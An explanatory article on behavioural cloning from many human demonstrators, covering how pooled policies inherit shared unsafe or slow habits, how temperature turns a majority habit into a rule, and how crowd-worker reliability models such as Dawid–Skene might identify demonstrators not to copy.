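# Identifying which human demonstrators a cloned policy should not imitate

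## Cloning one policy from many people

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of people doing it. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the system learns to predict what a person did from the situation they were in. Engineers use it to train robot arms, self-driving cars and software that operates a computer. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, credit the method to Widrow and Smith in 1964, and many roboticists cite ALVINN, Dean Pomerleau's 1989 neural network for steering a vehicle.

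A cloned policy copies whatever people did, including things they should not have done. With a single demonstrator (a person whose recorded behaviour serves as training data), the remedy is to choose that person well. Large datasets come from many demonstrators, some of whom have unsafe habits, and often nobody has marked the unsafe acts in the recordings. Statisticians faced a similar problem with crowd workers, people who label images or text online for small payments, and built models that estimate each worker's reliability without an answer key. Researchers have since applied those models to demonstrators. Whether the models can identify the people a system should not copy depends partly on how cloning uses pooled data.

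### The loss and its best fit

A state, s, is everything the learner gets to see at one moment, such as camera images, joint angles or speed. An action, a, is what the person did next. A policy, π(a | s), gives a probability to each action in each state. Today it is usually a neural network with adjustable weights θ, and training looks for the weights that minimise

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(a | s)

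where the sum runs over all N recorded pairs of state and action. If the network gave probability 0.9 to the action the person took, the penalty is about 0.1. At probability 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so the network pays heavily for ruling out something a person did.

Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, show that minimising this loss amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human's policy to the clone's, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats the same procedure as maximum likelihood estimation, which converges on the expert's behaviour as data accumulates, provided the network can represent it. Both results guarantee a faithful copy, but the loss has no term for whether the copied action was wise. Textbook statements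 of the method assume that the demonstrators act well. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026), for instance, starts from demonstrations by experts.

Now suppose several people supplied the data. Take one state, and say the recordings contain n visits to it, of which n(a) led to action a. This state's share of the loss is proportional to −Σ n(a) log π(a | s), and since the probabilities must add up to one, the minimum lies at π(a | s) = n(a)/n. The clone's probabilities match the observed frequencies. Next, split the visits by person. Demonstrator i made nᵢ of them and acted on a policy πᵢ, so with plenty of data n(a) is close to Σ nᵢ πᵢ(a | s). Dividing by n gives

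π_pool(a | s) = Σᵢ p(i | s) πᵢ(a | s), with p(i | s) = nᵢ/n.

The pooled policy is an average of the demonstrators' policies, weighted by how often each demonstrator visits the state. Zhan and colleagues derive it for an observer who clones several experts without knowing which one acted when. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) uses it to describe recordings from a set of unknown policies.

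The weights depend on how much data each person recorded. Someone who recorded ten times as many hours as a colleague, over the same situations, counts ten times as much. The weights also change from state to state. Careful people seldom get into trouble, so reckless people supply nearly all the examples of what to do once in it.

A pooled policy also averages afresh at every step, so it can begin a manoeuvre in one person's manner and finish it in another's. Lawson and colleagues note that the pooled policy visits each state as often as the demonstrators did on average, but that what follows a given state and action generally differs from what followed in the demonstrations. Zhan and colleagues turned this into a defence against copying. They trained two simulated experts to reach the corner of a ten-by-ten grid, with one point lost per step, while making their pooled clone as slow as possible.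 The experts lost 15.27 points on average, the clone lost 45.18, and an optimal policy would have lost 9. Human demonstrators don't coordinate to defeat copying, so the size of the effect is little guide to ordinary data, but the result does prove that averaging competent policies can produce an incompetent one.

Two qualifications apply in practice. First, some versions of cloning minimise the squared distance between predicted and recorded actions. Their best fit is the mean action, which can be one that nobody took. For example, if half the drivers swerve left and half swerve equally far right, the mean is to drive straight on. Second, a real network cannot match the average equally well everywhere. Parekh and colleagues rewrite the loss as a sum over distinct behaviours, each weighted by its share of the data, and conclude that standard cloning favours the behaviours that appear most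 often in the recordings. In their example, most of the data shows a robot arm reaching for its goal and only a little shows it moving around an obstacle. Moments that matter for safety tend to be similarly scarce. Parekh and colleagues point out that driving data contains few pedestrians who step out from behind something.

### Skill, style and safety at a stop sign

Suppose a dataset records many drivers approaching a junction with a stop sign. The state is the car's speed, its distance from the line and whatever the driver can see of the crossing road. In this simplified example there are two actions, coming to a full stop or slowing down and rolling through. Some drivers nearly always stop and others nearly always roll. The pooled policy rolls about as often as the recorded drivers did overall, and nearly every recorded roll ends without incident.

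In 2023 Tesla demonstrated version 12 of its driver-assistance software, in which neural networks replaced most of the more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code in version 11. InsideEVs reported that at one junction the car slowed at a stop sign and crossed the painted line without halting. It also reported that Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said only 0.5 percent of people actually stop at stop signs, though that figure must depend heavily on how still a car has to be to count as stopped. Elon Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard now describes a network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans", which presupposes that someone has worked out which driving is safe.

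A demonstrator's skill, style and safety are easy to confuse. Skill concerns whether the task succeeds, such as whether the driver crosses the junction and arrives. Style is how the driver does it, such as braking early or late, or keeping to one side of the lane. Safety concerns how much risk the driver runs along the way, whether or not anything goes wrong. A nervous learner who keeps stopping and stalling has little skill but is fairly safe. A courier who rolls through forty stop signs a day without a crash is skilled but has an unsafe habit, meaning a repeated way of acting that raises the risk of harm even when the task succeeds.

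Differences in style are mostly harmless, but they can become a safety problem when the surroundings change. An employee of Objectways, an Indian company that records people for robot training, gave an example in NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026). Many Indian households eat from stainless steel plates. A robot that learned to pick those up could grip one hard or drop it without damage, but the same handling would smash an American family's ceramic plate. The risk therefore depends on where the policy will run rather than on any property of the demonstrator.

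Some recorded habits come from the equipment rather than the person. The Maniformer team's *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) describes operators who steer robots through a delayed video feed, overshoot, wait and correct themselves. The grasp succeeds, but the recording includes the pauses and detours caused by the delay. On tasks with a lot of physical contact, a control system that yields under pressure cut peak contact force by 55 to 71 percent compared with a stiff one. So if operators work on different machines, a model that ranks the operators may partly be ranking their machines.

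### Who the demonstrators are in 2026

The established kind of robot demonstrator is the teleoperator, who controls a robot remotely through a headset, hand controllers or a phone. The Maniformer team draws on more than 200,000 hours of teleoperation recordings, across more than 20,000 tasks. Demonstrations also come from video of people using their own hands. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that Memories.ai, a San Francisco startup that pays gig workers to wear a small camera, says it recorded over a million hours in its platform's first month of testing. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, also pays people to film everyday tasks. Other demonstrators did not volunteer. In a textile factory in Karur, in southern India, NPR met Shoba Kirubakaran, who earns $90 a month and was packing aprons with a GoPro camera on. She learned from the reporter that the footage was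 for training robots. Before anyone can clone a policy from this kind of video, developers must translate the hand movements into actions that suit a robot's body.

Office staff became demonstrators too. In April 2026 Meta told employees that its Model Capability Initiative would log their keystrokes and mouse movements, saying that its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme (Business Standard, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*). In June Meta let them pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then an engineer found that the collected data, including private conversations, was open to the whole company. Meta suspended the programme, as Washenko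 reported on 22 June (2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). Two months later it was still suspended, and Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the recordings.

An employer, or a platform that pays by the hour, presumably knows who recorded what. A laboratory that buys footage from a broker may receive only a code for each person, or nothing, and the Meta leak shows why a company might want to remove names. Even when names are reliable, a person's behaviour can change. Six of the Maniformer team's operators went from roughly 180–400 successful items per hour to 790–1,030 over five to seven weeks, so recordings under one name can include both novice and experienced work.

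### Six operators with known proficiency

Testing a method for telling demonstrators apart requires recordings from several people whose differences are already known. A common choice is robomimic, a public collection of robot-arm demonstrations that Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) published with *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. In its multi-human part, six operators used smartphones to control simulated robot arms while watching a video stream in a web browser. Each operator gave 50 demonstrations per task, for a total of 300 per task. Two operators were experienced (labeled "better"), two were adequate ("okay") and two were inexperienced ("worse").

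There are four tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can to another bin, fitting a square nut onto a rod, and a transport task in which two arms pass a hammer between them. The transport task needs two people at once, so its 300 demonstrations come from six pairings, such as better with worse, and no recording belongs to one person. Demonstrations from the less proficient groups took longer:

| Task | Better | Okay | Worse |
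|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 72 | 94 | 145 |
| Can | 143 | 181 | 304 |
| Square | 185 | 265 | 357 |
| Transport (pairs from the same group) | 461 | 636 | 778 |

*Average length of a demonstration in time steps, from Mandlekar and colleagues.*

Mandlekar and colleagues use length as a proxy for data quality and score the policies they train by task success. They call safety important for real-world use but leave it to future work. The labels "better," "okay" and "worse" therefore describe proficiency, and a method that recovers their order has recovered a ranking by proficiency. Ranking by length could even favor less safe behavior. A full stop at a stop sign takes longer than rolling through, so this measure would rate recordings of drivers who roll through as higher quality.

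In a smaller robomimic dataset, one experienced operator recorded two demonstrations of the can task from each of 100 starting positions, placing the can in the correct bin in one and tossing it out of the robot's reach in the other. Because the same person recorded both, a method that scores whole people cannot separate the good demonstrations from the bad.

### The question for a model

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, observe that standard algorithms treat all demonstrators alike and so learn the weaknesses of the worst ones. They ask whether knowing who gave each demonstration can improve learning. Their example is a large archive of chess games that records the players' names but not their strength. With enough games from each player, a learner might work out which players to imitate.

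Their aim is a policy that performs better. The safety question is harder. Can a model identify the people a policy should not copy when nobody has marked the unsafe acts? If the recordings have names, the model can compare everything one driver did at a hundred junctions with what the others did. If they don't, it must first infer which approaches came from the same driver, or at least the same kind of driver. Either way, unless some recordings end in a crash, the only evidence is that some people stop and some people roll. That may be enough to sort the drivers into two groups, but choosing which group to copy requires a further assumption. One option is to assume that most people are right, though Elluswamy's 0.5 percent figure is a reason to be wary of that assumption.

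## What a pooled policy inherits from its demonstrators

Averaging many people's actions reduces their random errors but not the habits that many of them share. Suppose a hundred drivers approach the stop sign, all meaning to halt one metre short of the line. If each misses by about half a metre, independently and as often too far as too short, the mean of their stopping points is off by about 5 centimetres. If forty of them habitually pull two metres further forward to get a better view, the mean moves forward by 80 centimetres. Recording ten thousand drivers instead of a hundred would not reduce that shift if the same proportion did this.

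Jia, Zhang and Manchester (2026), in *Behavioral Denoising*, work out the general case for policies that output a weighted combination of recorded actions. Let κ be a reference way of behaving, and let ηᵢ be the amount by which recorded action i departs from what κ prescribes. If the weights gᵢ add up to one, the policy inherits the error Σ gᵢηᵢ. When the departures are independent of one another, average zero and have mean square σ², the expected squared error is

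E‖Σ gᵢηᵢ‖² = σ² Σ gᵢ²

which comes to σ²/n if the weight lies evenly on n recordings. But if some of the recordings show a second way of acting, they all depart from κ in the same direction. They pull the policy towards that second way in proportion to their weight, however many recordings there are. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, call such non-random departures structured suboptimality, and list standard behavioural cloning among the methods that cannot handle it.

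This algebra doesn't determine which way of acting is right. If κ describes the drivers who pull forward, the drivers who stop short count as the error.

Random mistakes also cancel out only if the policy averages the demonstrators' actions. A policy that learns the full distribution of recorded actions and samples from it will repeat those mistakes about as often as the demonstrators made them.

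### Detours and jerks

In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer team tested what a real robot picks up from flawed recordings. They fine-tuned π0.5, a general-purpose robot control model, on a task in which the right arm picks up and places a block, then the left arm does the same. They trained four versions on 100 demonstrations each, replacing 0, 20, 50 or 80 of these with recordings that contained pauses and detours. The wrist paths in the replacements were on average 33 percent longer than those in the clean recordings and had about 1.8 times the jerk, a measure of roughness defined as the rate at which acceleration changes.

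Between the clean set and the most contaminated one, the mean wrist path grew by 21.5 centimetres in the demonstrations and by 19.4 centimetres in the policy's runs. The policy reproduced about 90 percent of the extra distance but only about 45 percent of the extra jerk. The time from first movement to final release rose 29 percent, from 25.3 to 32.6 seconds.

This roughly fits the algebra. Shaking presumably differs between recordings and partly cancels, whereas a detour is a long, consistent motion that a network can learn to predict. But the policies also became less steady in ways that plain averaging would not produce. Reversals of direction rose from 3.2 to 10.0. The model plans in short chunks of movement, and the mismatch in speed between consecutive chunks rose from 0.36 to 0.58 with only 20 percent of the recordings contaminated. The team conjectures that the flawed recordings pair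 the same state with more varied actions, so successive plans are inconsistent. The experiment covers one task and one model, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

Another of the team's experiments shows that errors can harm a policy even when they cancel out across the whole dataset. The team added offsets to the robot's readings of its own joint angles, keeping each offset constant within a batch of recordings. In one training set, the offsets summed to zero across the batches, but the policy trained on it succeeded in only 20 percent of trials, against 63.3 percent for a policy trained on clean data. These errors were in what the robot sensed rather than in what people did, but a constant offset within a batch is much like a consistent habit in one person, and another person's opposite habit may not cancel its effect.

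### The price of a slow operator

Working slowly can be a habit too. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how much it hurts a policy's performance. They used robomimic recordings from operators of known proficiency, taking the two "better" and the two "worse" operators on two simulated tasks, Square (fitting the nut onto the rod) and Can (moving the can to another bin). In their main experiment they trained 984 policies, varying the number of demonstrations and the share that came from the worse pair. Each policy made 100 attempts of up to 200 seconds. The researchers logged when each attempt first succeeded, so they could score the same attempts under any shorter time limit.

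Their measure is the data multiple: how many times as many demonstrations one group must supply for its policies to succeed as often as another group's. They fit a line to the log-odds of success against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, N:

log-odds of success = c + β ln N

The slope β is the same for both groups and the intercept c differs. Setting the two groups' success equal and solving gives

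k = N_worse / N_better = exp[(c_better − c_worse) / β]

On Square, with robomimic's usual limit of 25 seconds, k is 1.55, so about 62 demonstrations from the worse pair are as useful as 40 from the better pair.

| Time limit | Square | Can |
|---|---|---|
| 25 s | 1.55 | 1.88 |
| 40 s | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| 100 s | 1.11 | 1.61 |
| 200 s | 1.08 | 1.58 |

*Data multiple of the worse pair at four time limits, from Guo and colleagues.*

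On Square, policies cloned from the worse pair of demonstrators trail those cloned from the better pair mostly because they finish late. With 100 demonstrations, the worse pair's policies succeeded in 35 percent of attempts within 25 seconds and 52 percent within 100 seconds, while the better pair's rose only from 55 to 57 percent. On a logarithmic scale, the longer limit removes 75 percent of the gap on Square but only 24 percent on Can, where more time doesn't turn most of the worse pair's failures into successes.

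The policies were slow in much the same way as their demonstrators. In Square runs that needed only one grasp, the worse operators took 1.74 times as long as the better ones to get from grasp to success, and policies trained on the worse operators took 1.95 times as long as those trained on the better ones. The worse operators had to regrasp the nut in about a fifth of their demonstrations, and the better ones in 2 percent. With 100 demonstrations, the worse operators' policies regrasped in 27 percent of attempts and the better operators' policies in 9 percent. Going from 24 to 100 demonstrations raised the success rate of the worse pair's policies, but regrasping stayed about the same and the share of time spent pausing rose from 16 to 22 percent. Those figures include failed attempts, so some of the pausing may come from a policy being stuck rather than from a copied habit.

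Mixing the two groups raised the number of demonstrations needed by more than the worse pair's lower value accounts for. If each demonstration were as useful in a mixed set as in a set from its own group, a half-and-half set on Square would need 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1.55), or about 1.22, times as many demonstrations as a set from the better pair alone. It needed 13 percent more than that. The excess stayed at 13 to 14 percent for every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds, and on Can it was 9 percent. Standard training draws more often on the worse pair's demonstrations because their recordings are longer, but this appears to explain little of the excess. When Guo and colleagues retrained with every demonstration drawn equally often, the excess was 14 percent, compared with 15 percent under standard training on the same seeds.

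With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, the mixed policies even did slightly worse than those cloned entirely from the worse pair (47 against 52 percent). Pooling also hurt within the better pair, where at 40 demonstrations, policies cloned from one operator succeeded more often than a policy cloned from both. So part of the harm seems to come from differences between operators rather than from poor demonstrations. This may be because operators who move at different speeds give the network conflicting actions to predict from identical situations.

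The worse recordings are still worth keeping, since adding them to an equal number of existing better ones raised success on Square at all four dataset sizes tested. Paying for new ones is harder to justify because they took 1.93 times as long to record as the better ones. On Square with the 25-second limit, replacing the better operators with the worse ones saves money only if the worse ones earn less than about a third of the better operators' hourly pay.

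Guo and colleagues also trained policies on each of robomimic's six operators alone and compared them with the average "better" operator. The two "worse" operators had multiples of 2.53 and 1.41, and one of the "okay" operators had 1.58. A lower multiple means more useful data, so by this measure one "worse" operator supplied more useful data than an "okay" one. The estimate rests on only three training runs per operator, but a reliability model that ranked those two in the opposite order from robomimic's labels would not obviously be wrong.

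The study measures success and time, but not safety. An operator who is slow out of care could get the same multiple as one who is slow out of clumsiness, and a short time limit penalises both. The study does show that policies inherited pace and regrasping from people, although nobody had rewarded either. Policies would presumably also inherit an unsafe habit that people repeated just as regularly.

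### Playing better than the players

A clone can also outperform everyone it copied. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, on transcripts of human chess games from the website Lichess. They used only games by players below a rating ceiling and did not reward the models for good moves. Models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of about 1500. A third, with a ceiling of 1500, did not surpass its players.

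Plain cloning cannot produce this result. Suppose m players contribute equally to every position, and let R be the expected score of a policy. The pooled policy is the average of the players' policies, and R averages in the same way:

R(π_pool) = (1/m) Σᵢ R(πᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(πᵢ)

An average cannot exceed its largest member, so a model that draws its moves from the pooled probabilities does no better than the best player. The improvement comes from lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its likelier choices. In its usual form, a temperature τ turns the probabilities into

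π_τ(a | s) ∝ π(a | s)^(1/τ)

At τ = 1, the model's move probabilities are unchanged. As τ approaches zero, the model always picks the most probable move, which amounts to taking a vote among the players.

For example, suppose each player finds the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random among six poor ones. The pooled policy then gives the best move a probability of 40 percent and each poor move 10 percent. Sampling from this policy picks the best move only as often as each player does, while always taking the most probable move picks it every time.

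The gains in real chess were smaller. For the model with the 1000 ceiling, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the rate at which it chose the top move of Stockfish, a strong chess program, from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. The gain in its chance of winning averaged about two percentage points per move and came largely from a small number of positions. We would expect this if the vote mainly removes occasional blunders that different players make in different positions.

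Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the third model's training games, which may help explain its failure. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. If they are right, players rated 1500 largely share their remaining weaknesses, which a vote cannot remove.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed this up in a setting where they could control the errors. They invented a world of fictional facts and had simulated experts write about it, assigning each expert false beliefs independently at random. A language model trained on the writing of 100 experts, who each knew only 20 percent of the facts, answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature 0 but stayed close to the experts' level at temperature 1.

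They then drop the assumption of independence, on the ground that non-experts often share their misconceptions. A model can still do well, they show, if people write mostly about what they know. For two experts a and b, the better one in a given situation has to be the one who supplies more of the data there, at least on average:

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r is an expert's expected score in a situation and g is the expert's share of the data on that situation. Lawyers probably satisfy this condition when they write about law. Drivers may not, because reckless drivers supply most of the data on dangerous situations. The condition fails in those situations unless practice has made reckless drivers better than careful ones at escaping danger.

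### When the vote goes to the habit

If 60 percent of the recorded approaches in the stop sign example roll through, the clone rolls through 60 percent of the time at τ = 1, 69 percent at τ = 0.5, and 88 percent at τ = 0.2. The rate approaches 100 percent as τ approaches zero. Lowering τ produced a chess player better than its mediocre demonstrators, but here it makes a common bad habit universal. It also makes the policy less noisy, so anyone who judges the policy by smoothness or completed trips will see an improvement.

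If only 10 percent of the approaches roll through, the same procedure helps. At τ = 0.5 the clone rolls through about 1 percent of the time, and nobody has to identify the demonstrators responsible. Robot researchers often get some of this benefit unintentionally. For instance, Guo and colleagues follow robomimic in running their policies with little randomness.

That remedy can fail because the vote uses the pooled policy's weights, which count recorded actions rather than people. A small minority of drivers can decide the vote wherever they supplied most of the data. Counting each driver once would correct for unequal hours, but it wouldn't help in situations where the careful drivers left no recordings. Giving more weight to reliable drivers would require an estimate of who is reliable.

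## How crowd-worker models estimate reliability without an answer key

Doctors who code the same patient's history can disagree, and often no later evidence shows who was right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates from the doctors' answers alone. Many researchers later applied this model to crowd workers. It gives each worker a reliability score, whose meaning depends on the model's assumptions.

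### The Dawid–Skene model

Workers might be asked whether each photograph in a set shows a Bengal tiger. The model assumes that each photograph has one true label, which nobody observes, and that each worker has fixed error rates. These rates are recorded in the worker's confusion matrix, where entry A(j, k) is the probability that the worker answers j when the truth is k. Unlike a single accuracy figure, the matrix shows whether a worker is biased toward one answer. For example, a worker biased toward yes might give that answer for 95 percent of the tigers and 30 percent of the other animals.

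The model also assumes conditional independence: once we know the true label, one worker's answer tells us nothing more about another's. Any agreement between workers therefore has to come from the truth. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, call this assumption debatable, though they add that the model has proved very useful in practice. If d(k) is the share of items whose true label is k, the probability that M workers give the answers j₁ to j_M is

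P(j₁, …, j_M) = Σₖ d(k) · A₁(j₁, k) · A₂(j₂, k) · … · A_M(j_M, k)

Fitting the model looks circular. With the true labels in hand, we could count each worker's errors, and with the confusion matrices in hand, we could infer the labels by Bayes' rule, but we have neither. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between the two calculations, often starting from the majority answers as provisional labels. The E-step computes the probability qₙ(k) that item n truly belongs to class k, where xₙₘ is worker m's answer to it:

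qₙ(k) ∝ d(k) · Πₘ Aₘ(xₙₘ, k)

The M-step then re-estimates the confusion matrices by counting, with each item divided among the classes according to those probabilities:

Aₘ(j, k) = [Σ qₙ(k) over the items m labelled j] / [Σ qₙ(k) over all the items m labelled]

It also resets d(k) to the average of qₙ(k), and the next round begins.

For example, suppose the current estimates put three workers' accuracies at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and half the photographs show tigers. On one photograph, the best worker says yes and the other two say no. The odds of yes are (0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.4/0.6) = 1.5, a probability of 0.6, so the best worker outweighs the other two. The next M-step counts this photograph as 0.6 of a correct answer for the best worker and 0.4 for each of the others. Over repeated rounds, workers who tend to agree with highly rated workers get high accuracy estimates themselves.

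Dawid and Skene describe EM as "slow but sure". No round makes the fit worse, but the algorithm can stop at a local optimum, and which one it reaches can depend on the starting point.

### Three workers and their agreements

A simpler version of the model shows where the information comes from. It gives each worker i a single accuracy pᵢ, the same for both answers, and assumes that the two answers are equally often correct. Researchers call it the one-coin model. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, measure reliability on a scale from −1 to 1, which amounts to

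wᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1

A worker who is always right has w = 1, one who guesses has w = 0, and one who is always wrong has w = −1.

Now score each item +1 if workers i and j agree on it and −1 if they disagree, and let Cᵢⱼ be the average score. Two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong. For accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 this happens with probability 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, so the average score is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. That equals 0.8 × 0.6, the product of their reliabilities, and the same holds for any pair:

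Cᵢⱼ = wᵢwⱼ

Add a third worker with an accuracy of 0.6. The three agreements are C₁₂ = 0.48, C₁₃ = 0.16 and C₂₃ = 0.12, and anyone can compute them from the answers without a key. Multiplying the two that involve worker 1 and dividing by the third cancels the other workers out:

w₁² = C₁₂C₁₃ / C₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

So w₁ is +0.8 or −0.8. The same calculation gives w₂² = 0.36 and w₃² = 0.04. If all three roots are positive, the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, which are the correct values.

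Two workers would not have been enough to determine each one's reliability, because an agreement of 0.48 fits reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 as well as 1 and 0.48.

Bonald and Combes built an algorithm that applies this formula once per worker, using the two other workers whose answers are most strongly correlated with each other. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) extends the three-worker calculation to confidence intervals by dividing a worker's colleagues into pairs and using the triple that each pair forms with the worker. A confidence interval is useful when someone will drop a person's data because of the estimate.

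The precision depends heavily on the colleagues. Let a stand for the reliability of the two most informative colleagues available to check a worker. Bonald and Combes prove that, in the worst case, no method can estimate everyone's reliability to within ε unless the number of items grows at least in proportion to

(1 − a) / (a⁴ε²)

Lowering a from 0.5 to 0.25 multiplies that number by 24. A crowd of workers who do little better than guessing can therefore give many answers and still reveal little about who is good.

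### The missing sign

Agreement determines the size of each worker's reliability but not its sign. If the three accuracies had been 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the reliabilities would have been −0.8, −0.6 and −0.2, and all three agreements would have been the same. Each pattern of answers has the same probability in both cases, so more data would not help distinguish them.

The data do reveal relative signs. A negative Cᵢⱼ means that i and j tend to give opposite answers, so we can use the agreements to sort informative workers into two groups, but not to tell which group is right. This matters because a worker who is right 10 percent of the time is as informative as one who is right 90 percent of the time, if we know which is which. Bonald and Combes show that the best way to combine answers is a vote that weights each worker by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the worker's accuracy. The weight is 2.2 for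 an accuracy of 0.9 and −2.2 for 0.1.

The sign of the reliabilities has to come from an outside assumption. Shah and Zhou (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation*, list three common ones: that every worker is right at least half the time, that workers are right at least half the time on average, or that worker 1 is right at least half the time. Bonald and Combes make an assumption about the average, that the reliabilities add up to more than zero. If it is false, the estimates have the right sizes but the wrong signs. In a crowd where sixty people have w = −0.5 and forty have w = 0.5, the method would report sixty good workers and forty bad ones. The assumption about worker 1 requires nothing of the other ninety-nine, but someone has to know that worker 1 is better than chance.

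Even a true assumption about the average may be of little use when the camps are nearly balanced. Bonald and Combes consider two workers with reliability a, two with −a, and n − 4 others who are only slightly better than guessing. They compare this crowd with one in which the two opposed pairs have changed places. To tell which pair to trust, any method needs a number of items that grows at least in proportion to

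(1 − a)⁴(n − 4) / (a²b²)

where b is the sum of everyone's reliabilities. Halving b quadruples the requirement. The well-informed people cancel out, so the answer rests on the faint tendencies of everyone else.

The "true label" in this model is whatever hidden two-valued variable explains the workers' agreements, whether or not it is the correct answer. If the workers all judged photographs by whether the animal had stripes, the model would fit perfectly and assign high reliability to those who spotted stripes most consistently. Similarly, drivers' agreement at a stop sign could reflect local custom rather than the safe action. The sign ambiguity also carries over to imitation learning, where it can swap the labels of good and bad demonstrators.

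### Identifiability in the general model

With full confusion matrices and K classes, the ambiguity is in the class names. The data might reveal two classes, A and B, and how each worker responds to them, but not which one is "tiger". There are K! ways to assign the names. Researchers usually choose among them by assuming that workers tend to label items correctly.

Beyond that, the question is whether the answers determine the matrices at all. Some earlier methods established that they do by using the joint answers of three workers at a time. Ibrahim and colleagues use pairs instead, because counts for pairs need fewer shared items to become accurate. If Rₘₗ is the table of how often workers m and l give each combination of answers, and D is a diagonal matrix of the class shares, then

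Rₘₗ = Aₘ D Aₗᵀ

Laying worker m's tables side by side, one for each colleague, gives a large matrix in which Aₘ is a common factor. To extract Aₘ, Ibrahim and colleagues need the confusion matrices to be invertible, so that no class's column is a linear combination of the others. They also need, for each class, some colleague who almost never uses that label wrongly. One well-trained worker could meet this second condition for every class. That worker need not be identified, but must have labelled some of the same items as each other worker. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest assigning the work so that every pair of workers has some items in common. One difficulty in applying these models to sequential behaviour is that demonstrators rarely face exactly the same situation twice.

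Even when the answer is identifiable, an algorithm may not find it. Shah and Zhou prove that no objective function for this problem can be convex (shaped like a single bowl, with no local minimum that isn't also the global one) if it meets two mild conditions. Roughly, it must give a worker more credit for matching a confident answer, and it must allow for spammers, who answer without looking at the question. The mirror-image solutions suggest why. The correct estimates and their negatives fit equally well, but the point halfway between them, where every worker is guessing, fits worse, which is impossible with a convex function. The proof also covers the case where all workers are known to be no worse than chance, so ruling out the mirror-image solution does not restore convexity.

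### Hard items and narrow skills

The basic model assumes that all items of a class are equally hard, which can distort its estimates. Suppose half the photographs are so clear that everyone gets them right, and half are so blurred that everyone guesses. Each worker's accuracy is 0.75, so w = 0.5 and any two workers should have an agreement of 0.25. But their agreement is 1 on the clear photographs and 0 on the blurred ones, which averages 0.5. The three-worker formula then gives w² = 0.5 and an accuracy of about 0.85. This estimate is too high because workers are right on the same easy items, which raises their agreement even without collusion.

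Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, addressed this by letting images differ in difficulty as well as letting labelers differ in expertise. Kurve, Miller and Kesidis (2013), in *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention*, put both on one scale. A worker with skill s solves an item of difficulty t with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − t)))

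and otherwise guesses. The number a sets how sharply success depends on the gap. With a = 1, a worker two units above the item's difficulty solves it 88 percent of the time, and a worker two units below it 12 percent. For demonstrators, a correction of this kind would keep a driver recorded at quiet junctions from looking better than one recorded at busy ones.

Models that add a difficulty scale still rank workers in the same order for every item. In *A Worker-Task Specialization Model for Crowdsourcing*, Kim, Lee and Chung (2021) let the ranking vary by task type. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to classify athletes from four sports, and found that a person's accuracy varied widely with the sport. Their model gives every worker and every task a hidden type, and accuracy depends on the combination. The algorithm first groups the workers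 and then works out which group to trust for each task. It assumes that no group does worse than chance on any type of task, so it doesn't have to determine whether a group's answers are better or worse than chance.

Bias can also have several dimensions. *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder, Branson and colleagues, 2010) represents each image as a point in an abstract space and describes each annotator by competence, expertise and bias. In effect, each annotator draws a line through the space and answers yes for images on one side of it. Two equally consistent annotators can draw different lines, for example because one attends to shape and the other to colour. From yes-or-no answers alone, the model could recover what Welinder and colleagues call "schools of thought" among the annotators.

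### Clusters and schools of thought

On platforms where people choose how much to do, a few workers supply many labels and most supply only a handful, too few to estimate a confusion matrix for each worker. It can be easier to estimate one matrix for a group of workers with similar tendencies. *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing* (Imamura, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) describes a model that allows at most L different confusion matrices and infers which one each worker has, so that all the labels from a cluster help to estimate its matrix.

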